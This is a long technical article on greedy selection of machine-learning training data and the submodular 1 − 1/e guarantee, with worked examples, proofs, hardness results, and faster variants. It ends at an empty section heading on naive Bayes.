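# Greedy selection of training data and the submodular guarantee

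## Choosing examples under a budget, and what diminishing returns means

Data selection in machine learning means choosing which examples to use when using all of them would cost too much. A developer has a *pool* of all the candidate examples or prompts, and a *budget*, k, which is the maximum number of items they can select. They also need an *objective*, a function that scores every subset of the pool, with higher scores for better selections. A popular way to get a high score is *greedy selection*, which repeatedly adds the item that raises the objective most until the budget runs out.

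Greedy selection picks each example without considering later picks, so in general it can end with a poor selection. But if adding examples never lowers the objective and has diminishing returns, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value possible for a selection of the same size. How useful this guarantee is for training a model depends on what the objective measures.

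### Why select at all

The most familiar reason for a budget is the price of labels. In supervised learning, somebody has to attach the right answer to each example before a model can learn from it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid crowdworkers about 8 cents a label to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. GPT-5.2 did the same job for about a tenth of a cent a label, and classifiers trained on some 25,000 of its labels beat those trained on 3,800 human ones. The case for rationing labels is weaker where a model labels that well.

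Expert work is expensive. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that a single reinforcement-learning task (a problem and a grader that scores the model's attempts) typically costs $200 to $2,000. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the 600 annotations used to train one model for writing database queries cost about $60,000, while the computing for the training run cost $360. Their industry-wide estimate, that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024, is less reliable because it compares the revenue of whole labelling companies with the cost of only the final training runs of a few well-known models.

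Training costs money per example too. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 of compute for each task in a reinforcement-learning run, so a bad task can waste more than its purchase price. Long examples cost more than short ones, so a budget counted in items is a simplification, as *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) points out. Selecting examples also uses compute. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) counts selection and training against one compute budget and concludes that an expensive selection method is worthwhile only if a large enough training run follows. Otherwise, simple rules or even random sampling make better use of the compute.

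Testing can also be expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 test runs of AI agents, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. Repeating each run eight times for reliability would raise the cost to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). On older benchmarks of fixed questions, testers can cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. On agent benchmarks, choosing fewer tasks cuts compute by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, according to the same article.

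### Three selection tasks

These costs give rise to three tasks, which differ mainly in what the developer knows at the moment of choosing.

When the examples already have labels, the developer selects among them to make training cheaper or better. They can base the choice on the inputs, the labels, and even each example's gradient, which is the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters.

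In *active learning*, the examples are unlabelled and the developer chooses which ones to have labelled, usually in rounds. Hakimi and colleagues started from 30 labelled comments. In each of ten rounds, a selection rule picked the 50 comments that looked most informative, and the researchers revealed their labels and retrained the classifier from scratch, ending with 530 labels. When choosing examples, the objective can use only the inputs and the current model's guesses, which may be wrong. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists recent uses of active learning in language models, including choosing which model answers people should compare when developers train on human preferences.

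Choosing prompts to test a model is different again, because testing gives the developer knowledge about the model and improves it only if somebody acts on the results. The right selection depends on what the developer wants to know. If the aim is to estimate the model's average score, the prompts should give an accurate average. With 70 labelled test items, the method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) cut the squared error of such estimates by up to 28% compared with random sampling. A developer looking for failures needs prompts that provoke many different ones, and most of a representative sample would be prompts the model handles well.

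For the two training tasks, the ideal objective would be *model value*, the model's performance or safety after training on the selected subset. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (Fan, Xian and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem this way, then immediately replaces the objective because each evaluation takes a full training run. A pool of 1,000 examples and a budget of 10 allow about 2.6 × 10²³ selections. Greedy selection would evaluate only about 10,000 subsets, but training a large model 10,000 times is still infeasible. Developers therefore use a *surrogate objective*, which they can compute without training.

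### One pool, several objectives

For example, suppose a shop wants a customer-service chatbot and has a pool of four messages. Each topic's weight reflects how often customers raise it, and each message's quality score is a reviewer's rating of it as training material.

| Message | Topics and weights | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A: "My parcel came three weeks late. Can I have my money back?" | refunds 4, delivery 3 | 4 |
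| B: "Please send my parcel to a new address." | delivery 3, address changes 2 | 1 |
| C: "You charged me twice. I want one payment back." | refunds 4, billing 2 | 3 |
| D: "I can't log in." | passwords 3 | 2 |

An objective f assigns a value f(S) to each selection S, and the empty selection has value zero. The *marginal gain* of an item x is the increase in value from adding x to S, or f(S + x) − f(S).

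Suppose first that the objective is total quality. Message C then adds 3 whether the selection is empty or already contains A, B and D. An objective that sums fixed scores like this is called *modular*. It is easy to maximise by keeping the k items with the highest scores, a method called *top-k selection*. With a budget of two, this method selects A and C, for a total of 7. Much filtering of web text for language models works this way, with an automatic judge scoring each document separately.

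Total quality ignores the fact that A and C are both about refunds. A *coverage function* takes account of the overlap. Its value is the total weight of the things that at least one selected item covers, here the topics. Alone, C is worth 4 + 2 = 6. Once A is in the selection, refunds are already covered and C adds only the 2 for billing. This is what *submodular* means: an item's marginal gain never grows as the selected set grows. In symbols, whenever S is contained in a larger selection T and x is in neither,

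f(S + x) − f(S) ≥ f(T + x) − f(T).

Both objectives so far are also *monotone*, which means that they never fall when an item is added. This condition is separate from diminishing returns. Suppose the objective is coverage minus 3 points for each message the shop has to check. Then A alone is worth 7 − 3 = 4, while A and B together are worth 9 − 6 = 3. Returns still diminish, but adding B lowers the objective.

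If the inequality is reversed, the objective is *supermodular*, meaning that an item's marginal gain never shrinks as the selected set grows. For example, the shop might refund double charges but give only vouchers for late parcels. The chatbot might learn from A alone that every request for money ends in a voucher, and from C alone that every such request succeeds. It needs both messages to learn the rule. An objective can reflect this by giving 1 point per message and 4 extra points for having A and C together, so that C adds 1 point alone and 5 after A. A modular objective is both submodular and supermodular because it satisfies both inequalities as equalities.

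Many objectives are neither submodular nor supermodular. Bilmes (2022), in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of what a person would pay for coffee, tea, milk and lemon. Coffee and tea are substitutes, milk is worth more with either of them, and lemon doesn't change what the person would pay for coffee. One function contains all three relationships, so neither label fits it as a whole.

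### Why coverage and facility location have diminishing returns

A submodular objective has to satisfy the inequality in every case. Checking this directly only requires comparing an item's gain before and after adding one other item to the set, but even that is practical only for toy examples. Four messages require 24 comparisons, and for a pool of 1,000 the number of comparisons has more than 300 digits. In practice, people prove the property from the form of the function.

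Coverage has diminishing returns, and the proof is short. For any single topic, the first selected message that covers it adds the topic's weight to the objective, and later ones add nothing. A message's gain on that topic can therefore only drop from the full weight to zero as the selection grows. The objective is the sum of these pieces over all topics, and a sum of pieces with diminishing returns and nonnegative weights also has diminishing returns.

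*Facility location* needs no list of topics, only a measure of how similar two examples are. Its value is the sum, over all points in the pool, of each point's similarity to its most similar selected item. (The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby.) Suppose the four messages have these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
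| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Selecting C alone gives 0.7 + 0.2 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.2. If A is already selected, C improves the best match for only two points, itself (from 0.7 to 1) and D (from 0.1 to 0.3), so it adds 0.5. If D is also selected, C improves only its own match, so it adds 0.3. In general, for each point, a new item adds the amount by which it beats the best match so far, or nothing if it doesn't beat it. That amount never increases as the selection grows, because the best match never gets worse.

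Bilmes shows that facility location is itself a coverage function whose "topics" are levels of similarity, provided no similarity is negative. For example, message B has a similarity of 0.1 to D, 0.2 to C, 0.6 to A and 1 to itself. Selecting any message earns the first 0.1 of B's possible contribution. Selecting C, A or B earns another 0.1, selecting A or B earns another 0.4, and only selecting B earns the last 0.4. Each of these four steps is a topic to cover, weighted by its size.

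The gains of message C under all five objectives look like this:

| Objective | C alone | C after A | C after A and D | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality | 3 | 3 | 3 | monotone, modular |
| Topic coverage | 6 | 2 | 2 | monotone, submodular |
| Facility location | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | monotone, submodular |
| Coverage minus checking cost | 3 | −1 | −1 | submodular, not monotone |
| Refund rule | 1 | 5 | 5 | monotone, supermodular |

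### Three questions for every case

Anyone who selects data greedily and appeals to the guarantee has three questions to answer:

1. Is the objective monotone and submodular?
2. Does greedy selection come near the objective's maximum?
3. Does a high value of the objective mean a high model value?

The theorem answers only question 2, and only when the answer to question 1 is yes.

For example, suppose the objective is topic coverage on the four messages and the budget is two. Greedy selection takes A first, for 7 points, and then D, which adds 3 where B and C would each add 2, for a total of 10. The best pair is B and C, with 11, but greedy selection misses it because A has the highest coverage on its own. Greedy selection therefore reaches 91% of the maximum here, and the theorem guarantees at least about 63% on any pool. Top-k selection by standalone coverage would take A and C and get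 9. If an objective fails the theorem's conditions, greedy selection may still do well on a particular pool, but someone has to show that another way.

Question 3 is about the world, not the function. Under facility location, the best pair of messages is A and D, which scores 3.3, while B and C score 3.0. Topic coverage ranks B and C above A and D. Both objectives are monotone and submodular, and the theorem doesn't show which pair makes the better chatbot. Dong (2026) writes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, "The guarantee concerns the chosen set function, not downstream test accuracy." He adds that submodular coverage does not preserve rare behaviour unless the developer builds it into the pool or the objective. Under topic coverage, for example, a message about a dangerous product would score zero if it fell under no listed topic.

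There is evidence that the gap matters in practice. Hakimi and colleagues tried four active-learning rules, two of which select for variety, and none reliably beat random sampling. This may be partly because a language model had already filtered their pool down to comments about immigration. Fan and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of FineWeb, a collection of web text with 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). Removing near-duplicates produced a worse model than using the raw text. Filtering by quality scores helped early on, but the advantage faded as training continued, which they attribute to redundancy among the high-scoring texts. None of these methods greedily maximises a monotone submodular objective that rewards diversity, so the results don't bear on the theorem. But they are evidence against assuming that a more varied selection trains a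 better model.

Fan and colleagues selected data with an objective that combined quality and diversity, which raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score over 12 tasks by 3.2%. They did not use greedy selection to maximise the objective. On one diversity measure, greedy selection had taken up to 78 hours to pick 10,000 texts from a set of 100,000.

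## The greedy guarantee: proof, limits and variants

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection always reaches a fixed share of the best possible value, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The empty selection has value zero.
2. The objective is monotone.
3. The objective is submodular.
4. The number of items, k, is the only limit on a selection.
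5. In every round, the developer computes the marginal gains exactly and adds an item with the largest one. (Ties can go either way.)

Greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the value of the best selection of k items. This guarantee is 100% for a budget of one item, 75% for two, 70% for three and 65% for ten. As the budget grows, it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. The guarantee does not depend on the size of the pool.

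### The proof

Let O be the best selection, OPT its value, and S the set of items that greedy selection has picked so far. The *gap* is OPT − f(S). Before the first pick, the gap equals OPT because the empty selection has value zero.

If the developer now added all of O to S, the combined set would contain O. Because the objective is monotone, that set's value would be at least OPT, which would close the whole gap.

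Suppose next that the developer added the items of O one at a time. By the time an item gets its turn, others have joined S, so by submodularity it adds no more than it would have added to S directly. This means that the direct gains of the k items, each added to S on its own, sum to at least the gap:

Σ [f(S + o) − f(S)] ≥ OPT − f(S), where the sum runs over the items o in O.

If k numbers sum to at least the gap, one of them is at least 1/k of the gap. Nobody knows which item of O this is, but greedy selection adds the item with the largest gain in the whole pool, so it closes at least as much. Each round therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap, and k rounds leave at most

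(1 − 1/k)^k × OPT ≤ OPT/e.

The last step holds because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) for every x.

The argument holds for any number of rounds. After m rounds, the gap is at most e^(−m/k) × OPT. A developer who greedily picks 2k items gets at least 86% of the value of the best k items, and one who picks 5k items gets at least 99%.

The first condition matters when somebody adds a constant to an objective to make it monotone. *On Distributed Larger-Than-Memory Subset Selection with Pairwise Submodular Functions* (Böther, Sebastian and colleagues, 2024) uses an objective that sums the selected items' quality scores and subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar items. This objective is always submodular, but adding an item that resembles many selected ones can lower its value. To prevent this, the paper adds a constant δ to every item's quality score. Greedy selection still picks the same items, since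 every gain rises by δ. But the theorem now covers the value plus kδ, so the guarantee for the value itself is weaker.

The shop's second coverage objective, which subtracted 3 points for each message checked, shows how much weaker the guarantee becomes. Adding those 3 points back gives plain coverage. With a budget of two, the best pair (B and C) is worth 11 before the subtraction and 5 after it. The theorem guarantees 75% of 11, which is 8.25. Subtracting the 6 points for checking leaves 2.25, or 45% of the best value. Greedy selection picks A and D, which are worth 4 after the subtraction, well above the guaranteed 2.25.

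### A pool where greedy selection gets exactly 75%

The bound for a budget of two is exact. Suppose there are eight topics, each with weight 1, and three messages:

| Message | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Q | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| R | 1, 2, 5, 6 |

P and Q together cover all eight topics. But each message covers four topics, so the first round is a tie, and greedy selection may take R. P and Q would then each add only two topics, so greedy selection ends with six. The gap to full coverage shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2, which is the slowest decrease the proof allows.

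Greedy selection can fall short even without an unlucky tie-break. If topics 1, 2, 5 and 6 each weigh 1.01, R is strictly the best first pick, and greedy selection ends with 6.04 out of 8.04, still about 75%.

The same construction works for larger budgets. For a budget of three, take 27 topics and three messages that cover nine each without overlap. Add one decoy that covers three topics from each of these messages, and a second that covers two of the remaining six from each. Greedy selection may take the first decoy for 9 topics, the second for 6, and then one of the original messages for its last 4. It then covers 19 of the 27 topics (about 70%), which is again exactly the bound. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher showed that the bound is exact for every budget.

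### Why no efficient algorithm guarantees more

In the eight-topic pool, checking all three pairs reveals the best one. Large pools and budgets allow too many selections to check, and no shortcut gives a better guarantee than greedy selection.

In 1998, Feige, in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved this for coverage functions. If an algorithm runs in polynomial time (meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size), it can't guarantee any fixed share above 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. That would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The limit applies even to an algorithm that only estimates how much the best k items cover, without finding them. (The title refers to a related problem, covering everything with the fewest items.)

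Feige's proof turns a logic puzzle into a coverage problem. The eight-topic pool illustrates its main idea on a small scale. P and Q split the topics into two halves, and R and the set {3, 4, 7, 8} split them in a different way. Two halves from the same split cover everything, while two halves from different splits overlap and cover only 75%.

Feige splits the points into k parts in many different ways. The k parts of one split together cover every point. If the k parts come from k different splits, each misses a share 1 − 1/k of the points, independently of the others, so together they cover a share 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, the same expression as in the greedy bound. The coverage problem consists of many such systems of splits, linked so that a solution to the puzzle determines which parts belong together. If the puzzle has a solution, a selection within the budget covers every point. If every attempt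 breaks at least a fixed share of the puzzle's rules, no selection within the budget covers much more than a share 1 − 1/e. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee could distinguish these two cases, but distinguishing them is NP-hard.

An older limit is based on the number of times an algorithm evaluates the objective, so it doesn't depend on whether P = NP. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that try every possible set of q starting items and complete each one greedily. For a budget of ten, trying each item in the pool as the one starting item raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, but takes roughly one greedy run per item. They proved that, for a fixed budget, no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

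These limits concern the worst pools. They don't rule out better guarantees for objectives with extra structure.

### Curvature

The decoys above work because they overlap with the good messages. *Curvature* measures how bad such overlap can get. For each item, take its gain when added to the empty selection and its gain when added to all the other items in the pool, and work out what share it has lost. The curvature c is the largest of these shares. In symbols, with V for the whole pool,

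c = 1 − min [f(V) − f(V − x)] / f({x}), where the minimum runs over all items x with a positive value on their own.

A modular objective has curvature 0, because each item adds the same value whatever else has been selected. Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that greedy selection reaches at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the maximum, where c is the curvature. This bound is the usual 63% for c = 1, 79% for c = 0.5 and 91% for c = 0.2.

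Under facility location on the shop's four messages, message A is worth 2.4 alone but adds only 0.3 to the other three. It loses 87.5% of its value, more than any other message, so c = 0.875 and the guarantee is 67%. Under topic coverage, A adds nothing to the other three because C covers refunds and B covers deliveries, so c = 1 and the curvature bound gives no improvement.

One redundant item is enough to do this. If a pool contains two copies of the same example, each copy adds nothing once the other is present, under both coverage and facility location. People often select data because the pool is repetitive, and in those cases curvature measured over the whole pool will rarely improve the guarantee.

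When the curvature c is low, greedy selection no longer has the best possible guarantee. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) gives an algorithm that guarantees about 1 − c/e of the optimal value, or 82% at c = 0.5. It also gives a simple algorithm that guarantees 1 − c for any monotone objective with curvature at most c, whether or not it is submodular.

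### Unequal costs

If items use different amounts of the budget, as long and short training examples do, condition 4 fails. Greedy selection can then do very badly, even if it picks the item with the largest gain per unit of budget. Suppose the budget is 100, one item uses 1 and is worth 2, and another uses 100 and is worth 100. The rule picks the first item because its ratio is better, which leaves too little budget for the second, so the total value is 2 instead of 100.

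A simple repair is to compare the rule's selection with the best single item and keep the better of the two. Suppose the rule runs until the next item it would pick no longer fits the budget. The proof above, with shares of the budget in place of 1/k, shows that the selection plus this extra item would be worth at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum. By submodularity, the separate values of the selection and the extra item sum to at least that much, so one of them is worth at least half of it, or about 32% of the maximum.

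Trying every set of three starting items that fits the budget, and completing each by repeatedly adding the item with the highest gain per unit of budget, restores the full 63% guarantee. But a pool of 1,000 items has about 166 million sets of three. Faster rules can still choose badly. *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (2020) constructs a pool of 2n + 3 items in which three items form the best selection and greedy selection takes all the others.

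### Objectives that can fall

Without monotonicity, plain greedy selection has no useful guarantee, even if returns diminish. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 ordinary items worth 2 points each and one spoiler, which makes any selection containing it worth 3 points in total. This objective is submodular, because the spoiler's gain falls as the selection grows and ordinary items add nothing once the spoiler is selected. With a budget of 100 items, greedy selection takes the spoiler first, since 3 is more than 2, and can then never score above 3 points, although 100 ordinary items would score the maximum of 200.

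*Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives a natural example of such an objective. In a network with one-way links, a selection's value is the total weight of the links that lead out of it. Adding the item at the far end of one of these links removes that link's weight from the total.

Adding a little randomness helps, as in *random greedy*, which Niv Buchbinder and colleagues published in 2014. In each round, it lists the k items with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. If fewer than k items have positive gains, dummy items with zero gain fill the list. In the example, the spoiler is on the list only in the first round, so random greedy avoids it and scores 200 in 99 out of 100 runs.

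For any nonnegative submodular objective, random greedy reaches at least 1/e of the maximum, about 37%, on average over its random choices. In each round an item's chance of selection is at most 1/k, so after i rounds it is still unselected with probability at least (1 − 1/k)^i. By submodularity, adding the best selection O to the current one therefore gives an average value of at least (1 − 1/k)^i × OPT. Using this smaller target in the greedy proof gives an average value after k rounds of at least (1 − 1/k)^(k−1) × OPT, which is at least OPT/e. According to *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026), Buchbinder and Moran Feldman later achieved the same share without randomness.

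More complicated algorithms do better. They typically assign each item a probability, improve the probabilities step by step, and then choose a definite set. The best known guarantee is 2√3 − 3, about 46.4%, minus an arbitrarily small amount. *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Du, 2026) proved it for a class of constraints that includes a limit on the number of items. *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Lu, 2026) showed that no algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations can guarantee more than about 47.04%, so there is little left to gain.

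The guarantee drops further if the pool grows over time and the developer wants to keep a good selection throughout. Aggarwal shows that if only a constant number of selected items may change at each arrival, the best possible guarantee is 25% of the optimal value, even for an algorithm that knows in advance what will arrive.

Some objectives are neither monotone nor submodular. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a greedy search to combine short instructions into a prompt. They note that the classical guarantee doesn't apply, because an instruction can lower the score and its value can depend on which others are present. Tests on sampled combinations suggested that their score was nearly submodular (a *submodularity ratio* near 1), but they point out that rare combinations missing from the sample could lower the ratio.

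### Picks that fall short of the best

A developer often can't find the item with the largest gain, only one that comes close. Suppose each pick's gain is at least a fraction a of the largest available. Then each round closes at least a/k of the gap instead of 1/k, and the rest of the proof gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−a). For a = 0.9 this is 59%, and for a = 0.5 it is 39%.

Errors of a fixed size, by contrast, add up. If each of the k picks can fall short of the largest gain by up to ε points, the final value can fall short of the usual guarantee by up to kε points. This is harmless when gains are large. But gains shrink as the selection grows, so late in a run a small measurement error can be bigger than the differences between candidates, and the picks may then be close to random.

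### Making greedy selection fast

Plain greedy selection evaluates up to n candidates in each of k rounds, so the number of evaluations grows as n × k. Selecting 10,000 examples from a million takes about ten billion evaluations. Two standard methods avoid most of them.

*Lazy greedy* saves work by reusing old gains. Under a submodular objective, an item's gain never grows, so its last computed gain is an upper bound on its current one. The algorithm keeps the items sorted by these bounds and recomputes the gain of the top one. If the new gain is at least as large as every other item's bound, that item must be a best pick, and the algorithm adds it without recomputing the other gains.

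Suppose the shop has already picked A and D under topic coverage and can pick one more message. The remembered gains of B and C are both 2. Recomputing B gives 2 again, so B is a best pick and we don't need to recompute C. This saves only one evaluation here, but on real pools it often cuts the number of evaluations by a factor of ten or a hundred or more. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2014) reports "orders of magnitude speedups in practice", though the exact number of evaluations isn't known in advance.

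Lazy greedy makes the same picks as plain greedy selection, apart from ties, but only if the objective is submodular. Under the shop's refund rule, for example, A and C are worth 4 extra points together, and every message has a gain of 1 at the start. After picking A, lazy greedy might recompute B's gain, which is still 1. No remembered gain is larger, so it would pick B, although C would now add 5. Plain greedy selection would recompute every gain and pick C. Using lazy greedy on an objective that isn't submodular can therefore give a worse selection without any sign that something went wrong.

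*Stochastic greedy*, which Mirzasoleiman and colleagues introduced, evaluates only a random sample of the remaining items in each round and adds the best item in it. With a sample size of (n/k) × ln(1/ε), it needs at most n × ln(1/ε) evaluations in total, whatever the budget. For a million examples, a budget of 10,000 and ε = 0.01, each sample has about 460 items and the run takes about 4.6 million evaluations instead of ten billion.

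The guarantee is 1 − 1/e − ε on average, or about 62% in this example. In the first round, a sample of this size contains at least one item of O with probability at least 1 − ε, and every item of O is equally likely to be in it. The best item in the sample therefore closes at least (1 − ε)/k of the gap on average. A similar calculation covers the later rounds. The rest of the proof is the same as for picks that reach a fraction a of the largest gain, with a = 1 − ε.

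In one experiment, Mirzasoleiman and colleagues selected from 5,875 voice recordings of people with early-stage Parkinson's disease. They used a *log-determinant objective*, which measures how many different directions the selected items' feature vectors span, and how strongly. Stochastic greedy reached practically the same value as lazy greedy with much less computation. In some of their experiments, it never evaluated some of the items in the pool.

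At the scale of web data, memory is also a problem. Böther and colleagues calculate that greedy selection from 5 billion points, with ten similar neighbours stored for each, would need 880 gigabytes of memory. They spread the work over many machines, first keeping or discarding the clear cases and then running greedy selection on parts of what remained. This method selected 6.5 billion points from a pool of 13 billion. On two image collections small enough to compare, its selections were about as good as those of greedy selection on one machine.

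### A bound for one particular run

The 63% figure has to hold for every pool, including pools designed to make greedy selection perform poorly. After a run, a developer can usually prove a higher figure for the selection it produced.

The proof above showed that OPT is at most f(S) plus the direct gains of the items in O. Nobody knows O, but its k items can't have a larger total gain than the k items with the largest gains at S. Therefore

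OPT ≤ f(S) + (the sum of the k largest gains at S).

This holds for any selection S, so a developer can compute the limit after every round and keep the lowest. For the shop's topic coverage with a budget of two, the limits are:

| Selected so far | Value | Two largest gains | Limit on the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 7 and 6 | 13 |
| A | 7 | 3 and 2 | 12 |
| A and D | 10 | 2 and 2 | 14 |

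The best pair can't be worth more than 12. Greedy selection got 10, so it reached at least 83% of the maximum. The true figure is 91%, because the best pair is worth 11. In the eight-topic pool, the limit before the first pick is 4 + 4 = 8, which correctly puts greedy selection at only 75% of the maximum.

Plain greedy selection already computes nearly all of these gains, so the bound takes almost no extra computation. Lazy greedy's stored gains are never smaller than the current gains, so they also give a valid bound, though a looser one. Because the bound applies to the best possible selection, it can be used to judge selections from any other method.

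*Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (2021) develops a way to compute tighter limits of this kind. It shows that greedy selection often reached at least 95% of the maximum on a wide variety of real datasets and objectives.

### Why greedy selection usually beats 63%

The worst case occurs only when several conditions hold at once. In every round, adding any item of O must close exactly 1/k of the gap, and no other item in the pool can close more. The greedy picks must also reduce the marginal gains of all the items of O evenly, so that none of them later has a larger gain than the rest.

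Real pools are rarely so balanced. Some examples are much more useful than others, and greedy selection takes them first. Suppose the budget is ten and the first pick alone is worth 40% of the maximum. Even if the other nine rounds go as badly as possible, the final gap is at most 0.6 × 0.9⁹ of the maximum, so greedy selection reaches at least about 77%.

Redundancy also helps, although it weakens the curvature bound. If a pool has many similar examples, missing one item of O matters little, because a near-copy will do almost as well. And if the budget is more than half the pool, any two selections must share items. With a budget of 600 out of 1,000, the greedy selection shares at least 200 items with the best selection. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) proves guarantees that account for this overlap and improve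 on the classical ones when the budget is at least half the pool.

However, a selection can reach a high percentage of the maximum without being much better than a random one. Under facility location, the shop's best pair of messages is worth 3.3 and the worst pair is worth 2.8. The worst pair therefore reaches 85% of the maximum, and a random pair reaches 90% on average, so the theorem's guarantee of 75% is lower than what any pair would achieve. It would be more informative to measure how far greedy selection gets from the random score towards the maximum, but the theorem doesn't cover that measure, because subtracting the random score gives the empty selection a negative value. A developer who reports that greedy selection reached 95% of the maximum should therefore also report what random selection reached.

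### When only sampled values are available

So far, we have assumed that the developer can evaluate the objective on any selection. Sometimes they only have past observations. For example, a team might have trained a model on several hundred random subsets of its data and recorded how well each version did. It could then fit a function that predicts the score of any subset, and maximise the predicted score.

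In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) showed that this can fail badly, even for coverage functions. They assumed that an algorithm is given a polynomial number of sampled sets with their exact values, and must then choose k items. They proved that the share of the maximum any such algorithm can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, whatever distribution the samples come from and however much computing time the algorithm has.

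This is surprising because coverage functions are easy to maximise approximately and also easy to learn. With enough samples, an algorithm can predict almost exactly the values of most new sets drawn from the same distribution. But the best selection may be very different from the sampled sets.

The construction divides a small part of the pool into groups of k items. One group is good: its items overlap little and together cover a lot. In every other group the items overlap heavily, so the whole group covers little more than a few of its members. The remaining items, which make up most of the pool, are "masking" items that cover the same things as the groups.

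A small sampled set contains only a few items from each group, and Balkanski and colleagues choose the overlaps so that its value is the same whichever group is good. A large sampled set almost certainly contains enough masking items to cover everything, so its value doesn't reveal the good group either. An algorithm might work out which items belong to the same group, but it still has to guess which group is good. Greedy selection with unrestricted access to the objective could avoid this guess by testing larger and larger parts of each group.

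If the objective is monotone and submodular with curvature c, and the samples come from a suitable distribution, Balkanski and colleagues can guarantee nearly (1 − c)² of the maximum, which is 25% for c = 0.5 and nothing for c = 1. Their method estimates how much each item adds, on average, to a random set. For monotone submodular objectives in general, the best possible fraction of the maximum falls roughly as one over the fourth root of the pool's size.

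Richer observations can also help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) assumes that each sample includes information about the structure of the coverage as well as its total value. This makes it possible to achieve a constant share of the optimal value for some sampling distributions, but not all.

The impossibility result relies on specially built functions, and selecting from real training data may well be easier. But it shows that a fitted objective can predict the scores of random subsets very accurately and still lead to a poor selection. The team in the example would need to train on the subset it chose and compare the result with the best of the subsets it had already tried.

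## Simple learners whose accuracy is itself a coverage function

For most models, the objective that greedy selection maximises is only a surrogate for model value. Nearest-neighbour and naive Bayes classifiers come close to being exceptions. Wei, Iyer and Bilmes (2015), in *Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning*, showed that, under some assumptions, when either classifier is trained on part of a labelled pool, its fit to the whole pool is a monotone submodular function of the selected examples. The greedy guarantee then applies to the fit of the model itself. Wei (2016), in *Submodular Optimization and Data Processing*, gives the full derivations.

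Both derivations measure fit by the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the trained classifier assigns to the pool's inputs and labels. A higher value means a better fit.

### Nearest neighbours lead to facility location

A *nearest-neighbour classifier* gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It stores its training examples and compares every new input with them, so a smaller training set reduces the memory and computation it needs.

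The classifier doesn't produce probabilities, so Wei, Iyer and Bilmes assume a form for them:

- The probability of a label is its share of the selected examples.
- The probability of an input, given its label, depends only on the distance to the nearest selected example with that label. It equals C × e^(−distance²), where C is a constant.

With a fixed C, these probabilities don't sum to one for every selection, so the result is a score modelled on a likelihood rather than a true likelihood.

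The logarithm of the second probability is a constant minus the squared distance. To get a similarity that is never negative, take the largest squared distance in the pool and subtract the squared distance between the two examples. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of the whole pool is then

(facility location within each class) + Σ n_y log k_y − n log k.

Here n is the number of examples in the pool, k is the number selected, and n_y and k_y are the corresponding numbers for examples with label y. The first term compares each pool example only with selected examples that have the same label.

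The other two terms depend only on how many examples of each class the selection contains. The last term subtracts a submodular function, which can destroy diminishing returns. Wei, Iyer and Bilmes therefore require the selection to have a fixed size and the same class proportions as the pool, which makes both terms constant. This restriction is natural for nearest neighbours, because the pool's proportions maximise the middle term.

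A high likelihood doesn't ensure high accuracy, even on the pool, because the objective doesn't depend on how close each example is to the selected examples of other classes. Suppose a pool has red examples at positions 0, 0, 0, 0 and 6 on a line, and blue examples at 8, 8 and 8. The developer can select one example of each colour. Facility location selects a red example at 0 and a blue one at 8. The classifier then mislabels the red example at 6, which is closer to 8 than to 0. Selecting the red example at 6 instead gives a lower likelihood, but the classifier labels all eight examples correctly.

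### Naive Bayes leads to diminishing counts

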